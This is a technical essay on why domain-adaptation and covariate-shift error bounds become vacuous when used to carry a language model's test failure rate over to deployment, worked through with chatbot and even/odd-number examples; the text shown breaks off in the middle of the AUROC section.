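# Why domain-adaptation and covariate-shift bounds are vacuous for large language models

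## Carrying a measured failure rate from one distribution to another

Domain adaptation is a branch of machine learning that studies models built or tested on one kind of data and then used on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on existing users' mail and then installed for a new user, whose mail looks different. Theorists have proved many upper limits on the error rate on the second kind of data. A typical one starts with the error rate on the first kind and adds a measure of how far the two kinds differ.

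These inequalities hold for large language models as well as for spam filters. For language models, though, the upper limit on the failure rate tends to come out at 100% or more, so it rules out no possible failure rate. This is a practical problem because most evidence about how a language model behaves comes from test prompts, and the people who rely on that evidence want to know about prompts that nobody has tested.

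### A chatbot with ten failures

Suppose an operator runs a chatbot on 10,000 test prompts. A judge (a fixed rule, person or second model that decides whether an answer counts as a failure) finds 10 failures, a measured rate of 0.1%. Before opening the chatbot to the public, the operator wants to know how high the failure rate could be among real users.

The test prompts come from a source distribution, S, and real users' prompts come from a target distribution, T. Each distribution assigns a probability to every input the chatbot could receive. An input is the whole context, meaning the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. The chatbot's risk on a distribution is its expected loss there. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the risk is the probability of failure, written $R_S$ on the source and $R_T$ on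 the target.

In this simplified worked example, there are only three kinds of prompt, and within each kind the test prompts and the users' prompts are alike.

| Kind of prompt | Share in the test (S) | Share among users (T) | Density ratio (T/S) | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Programming | 19% | 30% | 1.58 | 0% |
| Role-play | 1% | 10% | 10 | 10% |

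All 10 failures in the test came from its 100 role-play prompts, a failure rate of 10%. Role-play makes up 10% of users' prompts, ten times its share of the test, so the failure rate among users is 1%, ten times the measured rate.

The density ratio in the fourth column is an input's probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. Importance weighting multiplies each observed failure by this ratio, which turns 10 failures in 10,000 into 100 in 10,000, the correct 1%. The method works here because the table is known, but nobody has such a table for real prompts, most of which occur only once.

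The last column uses the same entries for test and users, which assumes covariate shift. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, write the second condition as $T(Y \mid X=x) = S(Y \mid X=x)$ for every input $x$, where $Y$ is the outcome. If role-play prompts failed 10% of the time in the test and 15% of the time among users, covariate shift would not hold, and the users' failure rate would be 1.5% without any change in the topics people chose.

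They also assume overlap, which means that any input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The set of inputs that can occur is called the distribution's support. Suppose 2% of users attach a scanned document and no test prompt did. The density ratio for those inputs is infinite, and the test provides no evidence about them. Those inputs alone could add between zero and two percentage points to the users' failure rate, and two points is twenty times the rate the operator measured.

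The theory repeatedly uses two measures of distance between distributions. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the table, "the prompt is an everyday question" has probability 80% under S and 60% under T, and no event has a larger difference, so the TV is 0.20. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns gives the same number, ½(0.20 + 0.11 + 0.09) = 0.20.

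KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio, taken here over the users' prompts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(T\|S) = 0.6\ln 0.75 + 0.3\ln 1.58 + 0.1\ln 10 \approx 0.19 \text{ nats},$$

a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. TV can never exceed 1, but KL has no ceiling, and it is infinite when overlap fails. It also adds up. Two independent prompts from each side have a KL divergence of about 0.39, and the same rule applies to the successive tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes) of a single text, provided each token's contribution takes account of the tokens before it. Pinsker's inequality converts one measure into the other: TV is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. For the table it gives 0.31 where the truth is 0.20. Above 2 nats it gives more than 1, and so nothing.

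### The simplest transfer bound

Let $\ell(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Then

$$R_T - R_S = \sum_x \big(T(x)-S(x)\big)\,\ell(x)$$

$$\le \sum_{x:\,T(x)>S(x)} \big(T(x)-S(x)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(S,T).$$

The first line relies on covariate shift, which means that $\ell(x)$ is the same under both distributions. The second line drops every input that is rarer among users than in the test, where the terms are negative or zero, and sets the loss to its maximum of 1 on all the others. This leaves the difference between the probabilities that T and S assign to the event where T is larger. No event has a larger difference, so this one equals TV, and target risk is at most source risk plus TV. For the chatbot, the bound is 0.1% + 20% = 20.1%, while the true rate is 1%.

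No bound that uses only source risk and TV can be tighter, even though the proof looks wasteful. Suppose one kind of prompt makes up 0.1% of the test and 20.1% of real use, with everything else shrinking in proportion, and the chatbot fails on every such prompt and on no others. Source risk is then 0.1%, TV is 0.20, and target risk is 20.1%, exactly the sum of the two. To rule this case out, a bound needs further information about where the failures lie or which kinds of difference between S and T could matter.

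Most of domain adaptation theory is an attempt to supply that information. Ben-David and colleagues begin from a version of the same inequality, with an extra term for inputs whose correct label differs between the two domains. Their distance is twice the TV, so for the chatbot their version would give 40.1%; Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, writes the bound with TV itself. Ben-David and colleagues then abandon this distance because finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions, and because TV takes the worst case over all events, including events unrelated to any error the classifier could make. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, give the same two reasons for moving to the H-divergence, which counts only the differences that a given class of classifiers can detect.

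### Vacuous, loose, and merely uncertain

A bound of 20.1% is valid and rules out the possibility that the chatbot is failing half its users, but it is too loose to help an operator who would withdraw the product at a 1% failure rate. A vacuous bound is worse, because it allows every value the risk could have. The bound in the example would become vacuous if the TV were 0.999 or more, because the limit would then reach 100%.

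In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) computed upper bounds on the error rate of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when it was given different prompts for recognizing hate speech. For a handwritten prompt and an uninformative prior, the bound was 197.7%, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The error rate on test data was 14.5%. The tightest bound, 46.8%, came from an automatic search for a prompt that would make the bound small. This bound is not vacuous, but it is about four times the measured error rate of 11.2%.

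That experiment involved no shift, because the bounds were computed from and applied to data from the same distribution. All the slack therefore came from learning from a limited sample. The chatbot has both sampling error and shift error, which are separate problems that need different solutions.

Ten failures in 10,000 prompts give only an estimate of the source risk. If the test prompts are independent draws from S, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 1.3% with 95% confidence. The binary KL inequality, which measures the gap between observed and true rates by a KL divergence, gives 0.2% at the same confidence. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves that the KL inequality is always at least as tight as Hoeffding's and much tighter when the observed rate is small. More testing would lower the KL limit further, to about 0.11% with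 1,000 failures in a million prompts.

None of this changes the shift between test and use. After a million test prompts, the total variation distance between them is still 0.20, and the bound on the users' failure rate has fallen from 20.2% to 20.1%.

### A classifier without labels, or a model with a record

The theory was developed for a learning problem in which the learner has many labeled examples from one domain, the source, and few or none from another, the target. Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution over inputs together with a labeling function, which gives the correct answer for each input. A language model fits this description when, for example, a company fine-tunes it to detect abusive comments on one website and then runs it on another that has no labeled comments.

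Here the correct labels come from the world, so assuming covariate shift means assuming that the same comment is abusive on both sites or on neither. That can easily be false, since an insult in one community can be a greeting in another. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that the assumption cannot be verified statistically. Unlabeled comments from the second site show how the mix of inputs has changed, but not whether the labels have. Sampling error is also harder to control, because training picked the classifier out of a huge class for its low error on the same data used to measure that error, and a bound has to account for that selection.

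The operator of the chatbot has a different problem. The model is finished. No one is choosing among hypotheses, and the loss does not compare an output with a label that exists somewhere out of reach. The model receives a context $x$, produces an answer $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and the judge applies a rule $g(x,y)$ that returns 1 for a failure. The expected loss is

$$\ell(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, g(x,y),$$

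and nothing on the right-hand side depends on whether $x$ came from a tester or a customer. If the same context goes in, the chance of failure is the same. Covariate shift, a doubtful assumption about the two websites, holds here by construction. What the operator lacks before launch is the users' prompts. Given a prompt, the operator can run the model and put the answer before the judge.

The construction requires $x$ to contain everything that affects whether the model fails. If the log keeps only the user's message, and the system prompt changed between testing and release, the same message can fail 0.1% of the time in the test and 1% of the time in use. What counts as a failure can also depend on who is asking. A correct adult dose is a dangerous answer for a child, and the text may not show that the user is a child. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*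 (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) assumes that covariate shift and overlap hold given the text plus a set of outside variables, such as attributes of the people who wrote or labeled it, which usually go unmeasured. Leaving these variables out biases any estimate of the target risk.

Recording more of the context makes the covariate-shift assumption hold, but each added detail is another respect in which S and T can differ, so TV can rise and never falls. In the case of the changed system prompt, including that prompt in $x$ makes the assumption true again, but then no full context in the test ever occurs in deployment, so the TV is 1 and the bound is 100.1%.

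### When the prompts change and when the model changes

So far we have assumed that the model is fixed and its inputs shift, and real prompts do shift. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares English-language prompts across months, user groups and places in WildChat, a collection of a million real queries to OpenAI's models. Its clearest measure is MAUVE, a similarity score for collections of text that approaches 0 as the collections become less alike. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and only 0.05 between regions. It can't replace TV in the bound above, because it is computed from a simplified numerical summary of the texts, but scores like these make it hard to believe that a test set from one population represents another.

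In the same study, models fine-tuned on prompts from an earlier period, or from another user group or place, lost an average of 73% of head-to-head comparisons against models whose fine-tuning data covered the period, group or place of the test prompts. Between user groups alone, the average was 88%. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the 73% is the share lost, not a fall in accuracy. Both models in each comparison face the same prompts but differ in their training, so the result measures the effect of training on the wrong prompts. It does not measure how often one finished model will fail when its prompts change, which is what the operator wants to know.

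Operators also replace their models. An update can raise the chatbot's failure rate from 0.1% to 5% even if the users and their prompts stay the same, so that the TV between old and new contexts is zero. The covariate-shift assumption fails for contexts here because the update changes $p(y \mid x)$ to a different function $q(y \mid x)$. The theory still applies if we treat the context and answer together as the input. The judge's verdict on a pair doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, so the same two-line proof shows that the failure rate rises by at most the TV between the two models' answers, averaged over contexts. If that average is 0.02, the updated chatbot fails at most 2.1% of the time.

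An operator with both models can compute the probability each assigns to any particular answer, but no comparable formula gives the probability that a member of the public will type a particular prompt.

In a long conversation, the model's answers become part of the context for the next turn, and users respond to those answers. Updating the model therefore also changes its inputs from the second turn onward, even if the same people open with the same first messages.

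## How divergence bounds are built

Suppose the source S is uniform on the hundred even numbers from 0 to 199 and the target T is uniform on the hundred odd ones. No number can occur in both, so the total variation distance is 1 and the simplest transfer bound allows any target risk. Yet for many tasks the two distributions are practically interchangeable. For example, if a classifier meant to recognize numbers of 100 or more mistakenly uses a cutoff of 90, it errs on 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98 in the source and on 91, 93, 95, 97 and 99 in the target, so its error rate is 5% in both.

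TV reaches 1 because of a single event, "the number is even", and a cutoff classifier could hardly make its mistakes on exactly that event. Two cutoff classifiers disagree on a run of consecutive numbers. The counts of even and odd numbers in any such run differ by at most one, so the run's probabilities under S and T differ by at most 0.01. If we count only these events, the distance between S and T falls from 1 to 0.01.

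The divergence returns to 1 once the class includes a classifier that answers "yes" for even numbers and "no" for odd ones. If the class also has a classifier that always answers "no", the two disagree on every even number and agree on every odd one.

### Which events to count

Ben-David and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. For a class $H$ of yes-or-no classifiers, the H-divergence is

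$$d_H(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h \in H}\,\big|S(h=1) - T(h=1)\big|,$$

twice the largest difference that any classifier in the class can detect. It runs from 0 to 2. If $H$ holds only the classifiers "always yes" and "always no", the divergence is 0 whatever the two distributions are. If $H$ holds every possible classifier, it is twice the TV.

A bound on error needs a slightly different set of events, those where two classifiers disagree, because an error is a disagreement between a classifier and the correct label. Suppose half the test prompts are long and English and half are short and French, while half of users' prompts are long and French and half are short and English. A length classifier answers "long" on half the prompts in each set, and a language classifier answers "English" on half the prompts in each set. If $H$ contains only these two classifiers, the H-divergence is 0. But if "long"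 and "English" count as the same label, the two classifiers agree on every test prompt and disagree on every user prompt.

The remedy is to take the divergence over disagreements. The class HΔH (the Δ stands for symmetric difference) contains one event for each pair of classifiers, namely the set of inputs on which they give different answers:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h,h' \in H}\,\big|S(h \neq h') - T(h \neq h')\big|.$$

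For the prompts it is 2, the maximum. For the cutoff classifiers it is 0.02.

The first published version of the bound, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2006, often cited as 2007), used $d_H$ itself, and the English and French prompts are a counterexample. If the language classifier is always right, the length classifier makes no errors on the test and is wrong on every user's prompt, yet every term of that bound is zero except a sampling term that vanishes as the samples grow. A year later, in *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues replaced $d_H$ with half the HΔH-divergence and called this a "small correction". The 2010 paper keeps the corrected form, as do the formulas below.

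*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) drops the factor of 2 from the definition of the divergence as inessential, but keeps the ½ when restating the bound. Using both formulas as printed therefore gives half the correct divergence term.

### From source error to target error

Write $R_S(h,h')$ for the probability, under S, that two classifiers disagree. Let $h^*$ be the one classifier in $H$ with the smallest sum of source and target error, and call that sum the joint error, $\lambda = R_S(h^*) + R_T(h^*)$. The proof uses a triangle inequality: whenever $h$ gets a label wrong, either $h$ differs from $h^*$ or $h^*$ gets the label wrong as well. So

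$$R_T(h) \le R_T(h^*) + R_T(h,h^*)$$

$$\le R_T(h^*) + R_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$$

$$\le R_T(h^*) + R_S(h^*) + R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T)$$

$$= R_S(h) + \tfrac12 d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first line applies the triangle inequality on the target. The second replaces the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ on the target with their disagreement on the source. This adds at most half the divergence, because "$h$ and $h^*$ disagree" is one of the events that the divergence ranges over. The third line applies the triangle inequality again, on the source. Only the disagreement between two members of $H$ is transferred between distributions, so a small class of events can suffice even when the true labeling rule is complicated. Because the correct labels are not transferred, the bound also includes the term $\lambda$.

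For the classifier with its cutoff at 90, the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 1%, and $\lambda$ is 0 because a cutoff at 100 is right everywhere. The bound is therefore 6%, while the corresponding bound with TV is 105%.

In practice nobody knows the divergence and someone has to estimate it from samples. With $m'$ unlabeled examples from each side, Ben-David and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $h$ in $H$ at once,

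$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + \tfrac12 \hat d_{H\Delta H} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

Here $\hat d$ is the divergence between the two samples and $d$ is the VC dimension of $H$, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cutoff classifiers are about as simple as a class can be, with a VC dimension of 1, but the square-root term is still 19 percentage points with 10,000 numbers in each sample and 95% confidence. (The 2010 paper's own lemma would allow a 2 in place of the 4, since only half the divergence enters the bound.) The source error $R_S(h)$ is also estimated from a sample, so it needs its own allowance for sampling error. For a linear classifier of product reviews with a VC dimension of 1,601, the paper acknowledges that it has far too little data to get meaningful numbers.

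We can compute $\hat d_H$ by labeling the source examples 0 and the target examples 1, then finding the classifier in $H$ that tells them apart with the lowest error rate $e$. For equal sample sizes, the divergence is $2(1-2e)$. The best cutoff separates the even numbers from the odd ones with 50.5% accuracy, which gives a divergence of 0.02. A classifier that checks parity separates them perfectly, which gives 2.

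Computing $d_H$ requires the best linear separator between the two domains. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, so practitioners train a separator on a smoother objective instead. A worse separator gives a lower divergence, so this method underestimates $d_H$, which is itself lower than $d_{H\Delta H}$. An upper bound on error needs an upper estimate of the divergence, so the error is in the unsafe direction for a guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this in both their 2006 and 2010 papers, and use the estimate as a guide to which domains are close.

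### The discrepancy distance

So far every error has been a plain yes or no. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the method to losses with sizes, such as the gap between a predicted and a true severity score. Their discrepancy distance is

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(S,T) = \max_{h,h' \in H}\,\big|L_S(h,h') - L_T(h,h')\big|,$$

where $L_S(h,h')$ is the expected loss, under S, of one hypothesis's predictions when the other's serve as the correct answers. For yes-or-no errors this equals half the HΔH-divergence, so it is 0.01 for the cutoffs and needs no ½.

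Their bound also takes a different route to the target labels. Let $h_S^*$ be the best hypothesis in the class for the source and $h_T^*$ the best for the target. For any loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

$$R_T(h) \le R_T(h_T^*) + L_S(h,h_S^*) + L_S(h_S^*,h_T^*) + \mathrm{disc}_L(S,T).$$

The triangle inequality bounds the target error of $h$ by the sum of three disagreements. The first is between $h$ and the hypothesis with the lowest source error, the second is between that hypothesis and the one with the lowest target error, and the third is between the latter and the correct target labels. The bound measures the first two on the source distribution and adds the discrepancy to account for the change from target to source.

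The bound of Mansour and colleagues removes some double counting. Suppose there is no shift and the class contains one classifier, which errs 10% of the time. Then $\lambda$, the sum of its source and target errors, is 20%, and the bound of Ben-David and colleagues comes to 30%. The bound of Mansour and colleagues comes to 10%, which is exact, but only because its right-hand side contains $R_T(h_T^*)$, which is the target error itself when the class has one member. The theorem limits regret, meaning how much worse $h$ does on the target than the best classifier in the class, so it bounds the absolute error only if the best classifier's target error is known. Neither bound is tighter on every problem.

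Mansour and colleagues also replace the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on the sample drawn. Because this measure depends on the data, it can give a much tighter bound, but the bound is still vacuous for very flexible classes. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of about 1 in their normalization, so the sampling terms alone exceed 100%.

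### The joint error

Both bounds still contain a quantity, $\lambda$, that depends on target labels. Ben-David and colleagues judge $\lambda$ small enough to ignore for sentiment in product reviews, as do Blitzer and colleagues. This is a reasonable guess, because a classifier that counts praise as positive and complaints as negative should work for both books and kitchenware, so one good joint classifier probably exists. But confirming it would mean estimating $\lambda$, which requires the target error of $h^*$ and therefore target labels. As the 2010 paper notes, anyone with enough target labels would not need to adapt a source classifier.

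The even and odd numbers show how the target error can be large even when the divergence is small. Suppose we keep the cutoff classifiers but label every even number "no" and every odd number "yes". The classifier that always answers "no" then has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1. Half the divergence is still 0.01 because the inputs have not changed, but $\lambda$ is now 0.99. The best cutoff answers "yes" from 1 upward, which is right on every odd number and wrong on 99 of the 100 even ones. The bound is $0 + 0.01 + 0.99 = 1$, which is exactly the target error, but calculating $\lambda$ requires the labels of the odd numbers.

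Adding the parity reader to the class makes $\lambda$ zero, because that classifier makes no errors. It also raises half the divergence to 1, so the bound is again 100%. Enlarging the class can never raise $\lambda$ or lower the divergence.

Most of the field shares this difficulty. In their survey's table of learning bounds, Redko and colleagues mark 16 of the 24 entries as having a term that cannot be estimated from the data available in the setting.

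### What no algorithm can do

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no learning algorithm can manage with less, however many labeled source examples and unlabeled target examples it receives. The proof uses alternating points like the even and odd numbers above.

One theorem shows that covariate shift and an arbitrarily small HΔH-divergence do not guarantee low target error without a small $\lambda$. For example, let the source be the even numbers, all labeled "no", and the target be the odd numbers, labeled either all "yes" or all "no". Covariate shift holds in both cases because no number appears in both domains, so a single rule can label them all. The learner sees the same data in both cases and therefore behaves the same way. Every odd number it gets right in one case it gets wrong in the other, so its two target error rates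 add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more. Formally, for any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labeling on which the target error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

The companion theorem assumes covariate shift and a small $\lambda$, but not a small divergence. Suppose the source is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with the label "yes" everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, and the target lies entirely between 0.95 and 1. Each classifier answers "yes" below a cutoff and "no" above it. The best cutoff for the source is 0.85, where the classifier has a 5% source error and answers "no" on the whole target. A learner that reweights the source examples to resemble the target uses only those between 0.95 and 1, so it answers "yes" there. Reweighting therefore lowers the target error from 100% to 0% if the target labels are "yes", but raises it from 0% to 100%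 if they are "no".

The proof makes both cases consistent with covariate shift by interleaving source and target points in that last stretch so that they never coincide. The joint error is at most 10% in both cases, and no amount of data is enough to tell which case holds. The paper concludes that covariate shift is in a sense irrelevant. It cannot replace a small divergence or a small $\lambda$, and it adds nothing when both are small.

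These worst-case constructions rely on labels that flip between neighboring points, which may seem contrived, and realistic problems may be easier. Stronger assumptions help, but the learner may still need a lot of data. Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even with a simple target rule and very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these samples can be unlabeled examples from the target, which are easy to collect, but there are more than $10^{469}$ possible texts of just 100 tokens over a vocabulary of 50,000.

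### A representation can hide the problem

Raw text from different domains is easy to tell apart, so one option is to measure the divergence after mapping each input to a simpler representation. The 2006 paper tested this with a program that labels parts of speech, trained on Wall Street Journal articles and applied to biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, the estimated divergence was 1.796 out of a possible 2, and the error rate on the abstracts was 25.3%. A random projection to 200 dimensions cut the divergence to 0.223 but raised the error rate to 56.1%. A representation built around words used similarly in both domains gave a similar divergence, 0.211, but an error rate of 21.6%.

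The random projection also fitted the source poorly, which at least revealed the problem. Zhao and colleagues constructed a case with no such warning. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is "yes" above −½. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is "yes" below 1½. A classifier that answers "yes" between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both, so $\lambda = 0$. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both distributions uniform between 0 and 1, so every divergence between them is 0.

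After the mapping, though, the source label is "yes" in the upper half of the interval and the target label is "yes" in the lower half. Any answer a classifier gives at a point is right for one domain and wrong for the other, so its two error rates sum to 100%. A learner that reduces its source error to 0 therefore has a target error of 100%, even though the divergence is 0. The bound still holds because the mapping has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.

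Zhao and colleagues also prove a more general lower bound on the sum of the source and target error rates, which depends on how often each label occurs in the two domains. If half the source examples are positive and only a tenth of the target examples are, the sum is at least 7% for any representation that makes the domains indistinguishable. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, acknowledge that nobody knows how much $\lambda$ grows in practice when a network learns such a representation, and they assume it stays small.

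Covariate shift holds by construction for a finished chatbot as long as the input is the full context. It may not hold if the input is an embedding, the list of numbers into which a network compresses a text. Two prompts with nearly the same embedding can have very different chances of causing a failure. If prompts like the first are common in the test and prompts like the second are common among users, the failure rates can differ widely even though the embeddings match closely.

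Zhao and colleagues propose replacing $\lambda$ with a more transparent term, the average difference between the source and target labeling rules, which is zero under covariate shift. They state the resulting bound for any class, but the parity labels are a counterexample. The same rule, "odd means yes", labels both domains, so the new term is 0. The classifier that always predicts "no" has no source error, and the divergence term for cutoffs is 0.01, so the bound limits target error to 1%, but the actual target error is 100%. The divergence covers only disagreements between members of the class, so the inequality holds only if the labeling rule is also a member.

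### A fixed model and a fixed judge

That same condition is what remains when we turn from learning a classifier to assessing a finished model. The chatbot's expected loss $\ell(x)$ is the same function for testers and users, so there is no best joint hypothesis to look for. Let $F$ be any class of functions with values between 0 and 1 that contains $\ell$. Then

$$R_T - R_S \le \sup_{f \in F}\,\Big|\sum_x \big(T(x)-S(x)\big)\,f(x)\Big|.$$

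The proof takes one step, because the change in risk is this same sum with $f = \ell$, and $\ell$ is in $F$. The bound no longer includes the joint error. Mansour and colleagues give the corresponding bound for learned classifiers, where the gap between source and target error is at most the discrepancy whenever the class contains the correct labeling rule.

The bound is guaranteed only when $F$ contains $\ell$. If $F$ is the set of all functions, this condition always holds and the supremum is TV. If $F$ contains only $\ell$, the supremum is exactly the change in risk the operator wanted to know. Choosing a class between these extremes requires an assumption about where the model fails.

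In the chatbot example with three kinds of prompt, TV gave an upper limit of 20.1%, while the true failure rate among users was 1%. If the operator assumes that failures happen only in role-play, $F$ shrinks to the functions that are zero on all other prompts. Role-play makes up 1% of the test and 10% of use, so the largest difference is 9 points and the limit falls to 9.1%. If the operator also assumes that role-play fails at one uniform rate, they can calculate that rate from the test and arrive at 1%. Either assumption can be false without affecting the test results.

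The impossibility argument also applies here. Suppose again that the inputs are numbers, and that a model never fails on even numbers and always fails on odd ones. A test on even numbers finds no failures. With cutoff functions as $F$, the limit is 1%, but every user encounters a failure. A second model that never fails would have the same test record.

One might hope that it is enough for $F$ to contain a good approximation to $\ell$. If $f$ is that approximation, the inequality becomes

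$$R_T - R_S \le \sup_{f' \in F}\,\Big|\sum_x \big(T(x)-S(x)\big)f'(x)\Big| + \mathbb{E}_S|\ell - f| + \mathbb{E}_T|\ell - f|.$$

The last two terms play the role of the joint error $\lambda$, measuring the distance between the model's loss and the class. Test data can show that the first of these is small, but showing that the second is small requires knowing how the model behaves on users' prompts. For a fixed model, $\lambda$ and the choice of class therefore express the same assumption, and an operator who sets $\lambda$ to zero has assumed that the class fits the model's loss.

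### Other distances, other classes

Many later bounds have the same structure but take the largest difference over other sets of functions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) replaces the disagreements between classifiers with functions that are smooth according to a kernel, a chosen score for how similar two inputs are. The largest difference can then be computed without a search, from the average similarities within and between the two samples. The Wasserstein distance uses functions whose values at any two inputs differ by no more than the distance between those inputs. It equals the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn S into T.

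Moving every even number up by 1 produces the odd numbers, so their Wasserstein distance is 1. If the loss changes by at most 0.01 from one number to the next, the risks differ by at most one percentage point. If the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at a cutoff, the same method gives a bound of 100 points, although the true difference is at most one point. A function class that gives a useful bound for one model can therefore give a useless bound for another. For prompts, the loss would have to be smooth with respect to some distance between texts, and inserting the word "not" can change the meaning of a request while changing little else.

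Other variants take the maximum over fewer pairs of classifiers. The HΔH-divergence is a maximum over all pairs, including pairs that nobody intends to use. The disparity discrepancy fixes one of the two as the classifier being assessed and maximizes only over the other, so it can never be larger. Localized versions include only classifiers close to a good one, but *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) points out that such local quantities cannot be estimated in the standard setting.

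Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, go furthest in this direction. For a fixed classifier $h$ and any other function $h'$, they define

$$\Delta(h,h') = R_T(h,h') - R_S(h,h'),$$

the disagreement on the target minus the disagreement on the source. If $y^*$ is the correct labeling rule, then $R_T(h) = R_S(h) + \Delta(h,y^*)$ exactly. Nobody can compute $\Delta(h,y^*)$ without target labels, so they train a critic, a second classifier that agrees with $h$ on the source as much as possible and disagrees with it on the target as much as possible. The critic's discrepancy then takes the place of the unknown one.

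This requires only unlabeled target inputs and the assumption that the critic's discrepancy with $h$ is at least as large as that of the correct labels, $\Delta(h,\text{critic}) \ge \Delta(h,y^*)$. The assumption is weaker than requiring the correct labeling rule to belong to the critic's class, since it only needs something in the class to have at least as large a discrepancy with $h$. One argument for it is that the critic is chosen to maximize this discrepancy, while the correct labels are not. The "almost" in the title refers to this assumption. Training adds a further gap because the critic optimizes a smooth surrogate for the number of disagreements. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) examines whether optimizing the surrogate leads to the critic with the largest discrepancy, even with unlimited data. If it doesn't, the critic is too weak and the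 error bound is too low.

For a language model, the safest way to ensure that $F$ contains $\ell$ is to let $F$ include every function a network of the same size could compute from the same context. $F$ then contains the model's failures, at least if the judge is no more complicated than the model. $F$ also contains any classifier such a network could implement to tell test prompts from users' prompts.

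## Why the divergence term is large for language models

For a class that rich, the divergence between the test data and the data the model sees in use is at least as large as any such network's success at telling the two apart. We can measure that success by training a classifier to separate samples of each.

### Turning mistakes into a distance

The usual measure of this success is the proxy A-distance, where A stands for a collection of events, here the ones that linear classifiers can pick out. *Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks* (Ajakan, Germain and colleagues, 2014) computes it as $2(1-2\varepsilon)$, the formula already given for the H-divergence, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate of a linear classifier on examples it was not trained on. The 1.796 that Ben-David and colleagues measured between newspaper articles and biomedical abstracts corresponds to a classifier that is right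 about 95% of the time.

Much of the early work with this measure concerned product reviews. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied classifiers that predict whether a review is favorable, and used the proxy distance to compare kinds of product. The distance is only a rough guide to how well a classifier will transfer. Ajakan and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that shows this, using Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. A representation learned by reconstructing corrupted reviews lowered a standard classifier's error on all 12 pairings of source and target, including a drop from 22.9% to 17.2% from books to kitchen appliances. The same representation also made the kinds of review easier to tell apart, which raised the proxy distance.

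### A lower limit where a guarantee needs an upper one

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the exact relation between classification error and total variation distance (TV). The paper is about detecting AI-written text, but the identity holds for any two distributions. Suppose an example is equally likely to come from either. The best possible classifier picks whichever distribution gives the example the higher probability, and it is wrong with probability $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV})$. So if a classifier has accuracy $a$, TV is at least $2a-1$. For example, an accuracy of 80% means that TV is at least 0.6. This lower bound, $2a-1$, is half the proxy A-distance.

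A classifier's failure to separate the samples does not show that the divergence is small, because a stronger classifier might still separate them, as the parity reader did with even and odd numbers. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that the supremum is typically intractable to compute for neural networks, and that approximations to it give lower bounds.

Searching the class more thoroughly on the same samples doesn't help, because large networks can memorize them. If 10,000 prompts from a single source are split at random into two halves, a network can memorize which half each prompt is in and separate the halves perfectly. The divergence between the two samples is then 2, although the true divergence is 0 because both come from the same distribution.

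The VC-dimension allowance in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues corrects for this. For common network types, Breitholtz and Johansson give a VC dimension that grows at least as fast as $p\,l\log(p/l)$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $l$ the number of layers. With a billion parameters and 24 layers, this is about $4 \times 10^{11}$, ignoring constant factors. The allowance alone exceeds 2, the largest value the divergence can take, until the sample contains about 50 trillion prompts from each of the source and target distributions.

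### From AUROC to total variation

Studies of language models usually report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC here is the probability that a detector scores a random test conversation higher than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

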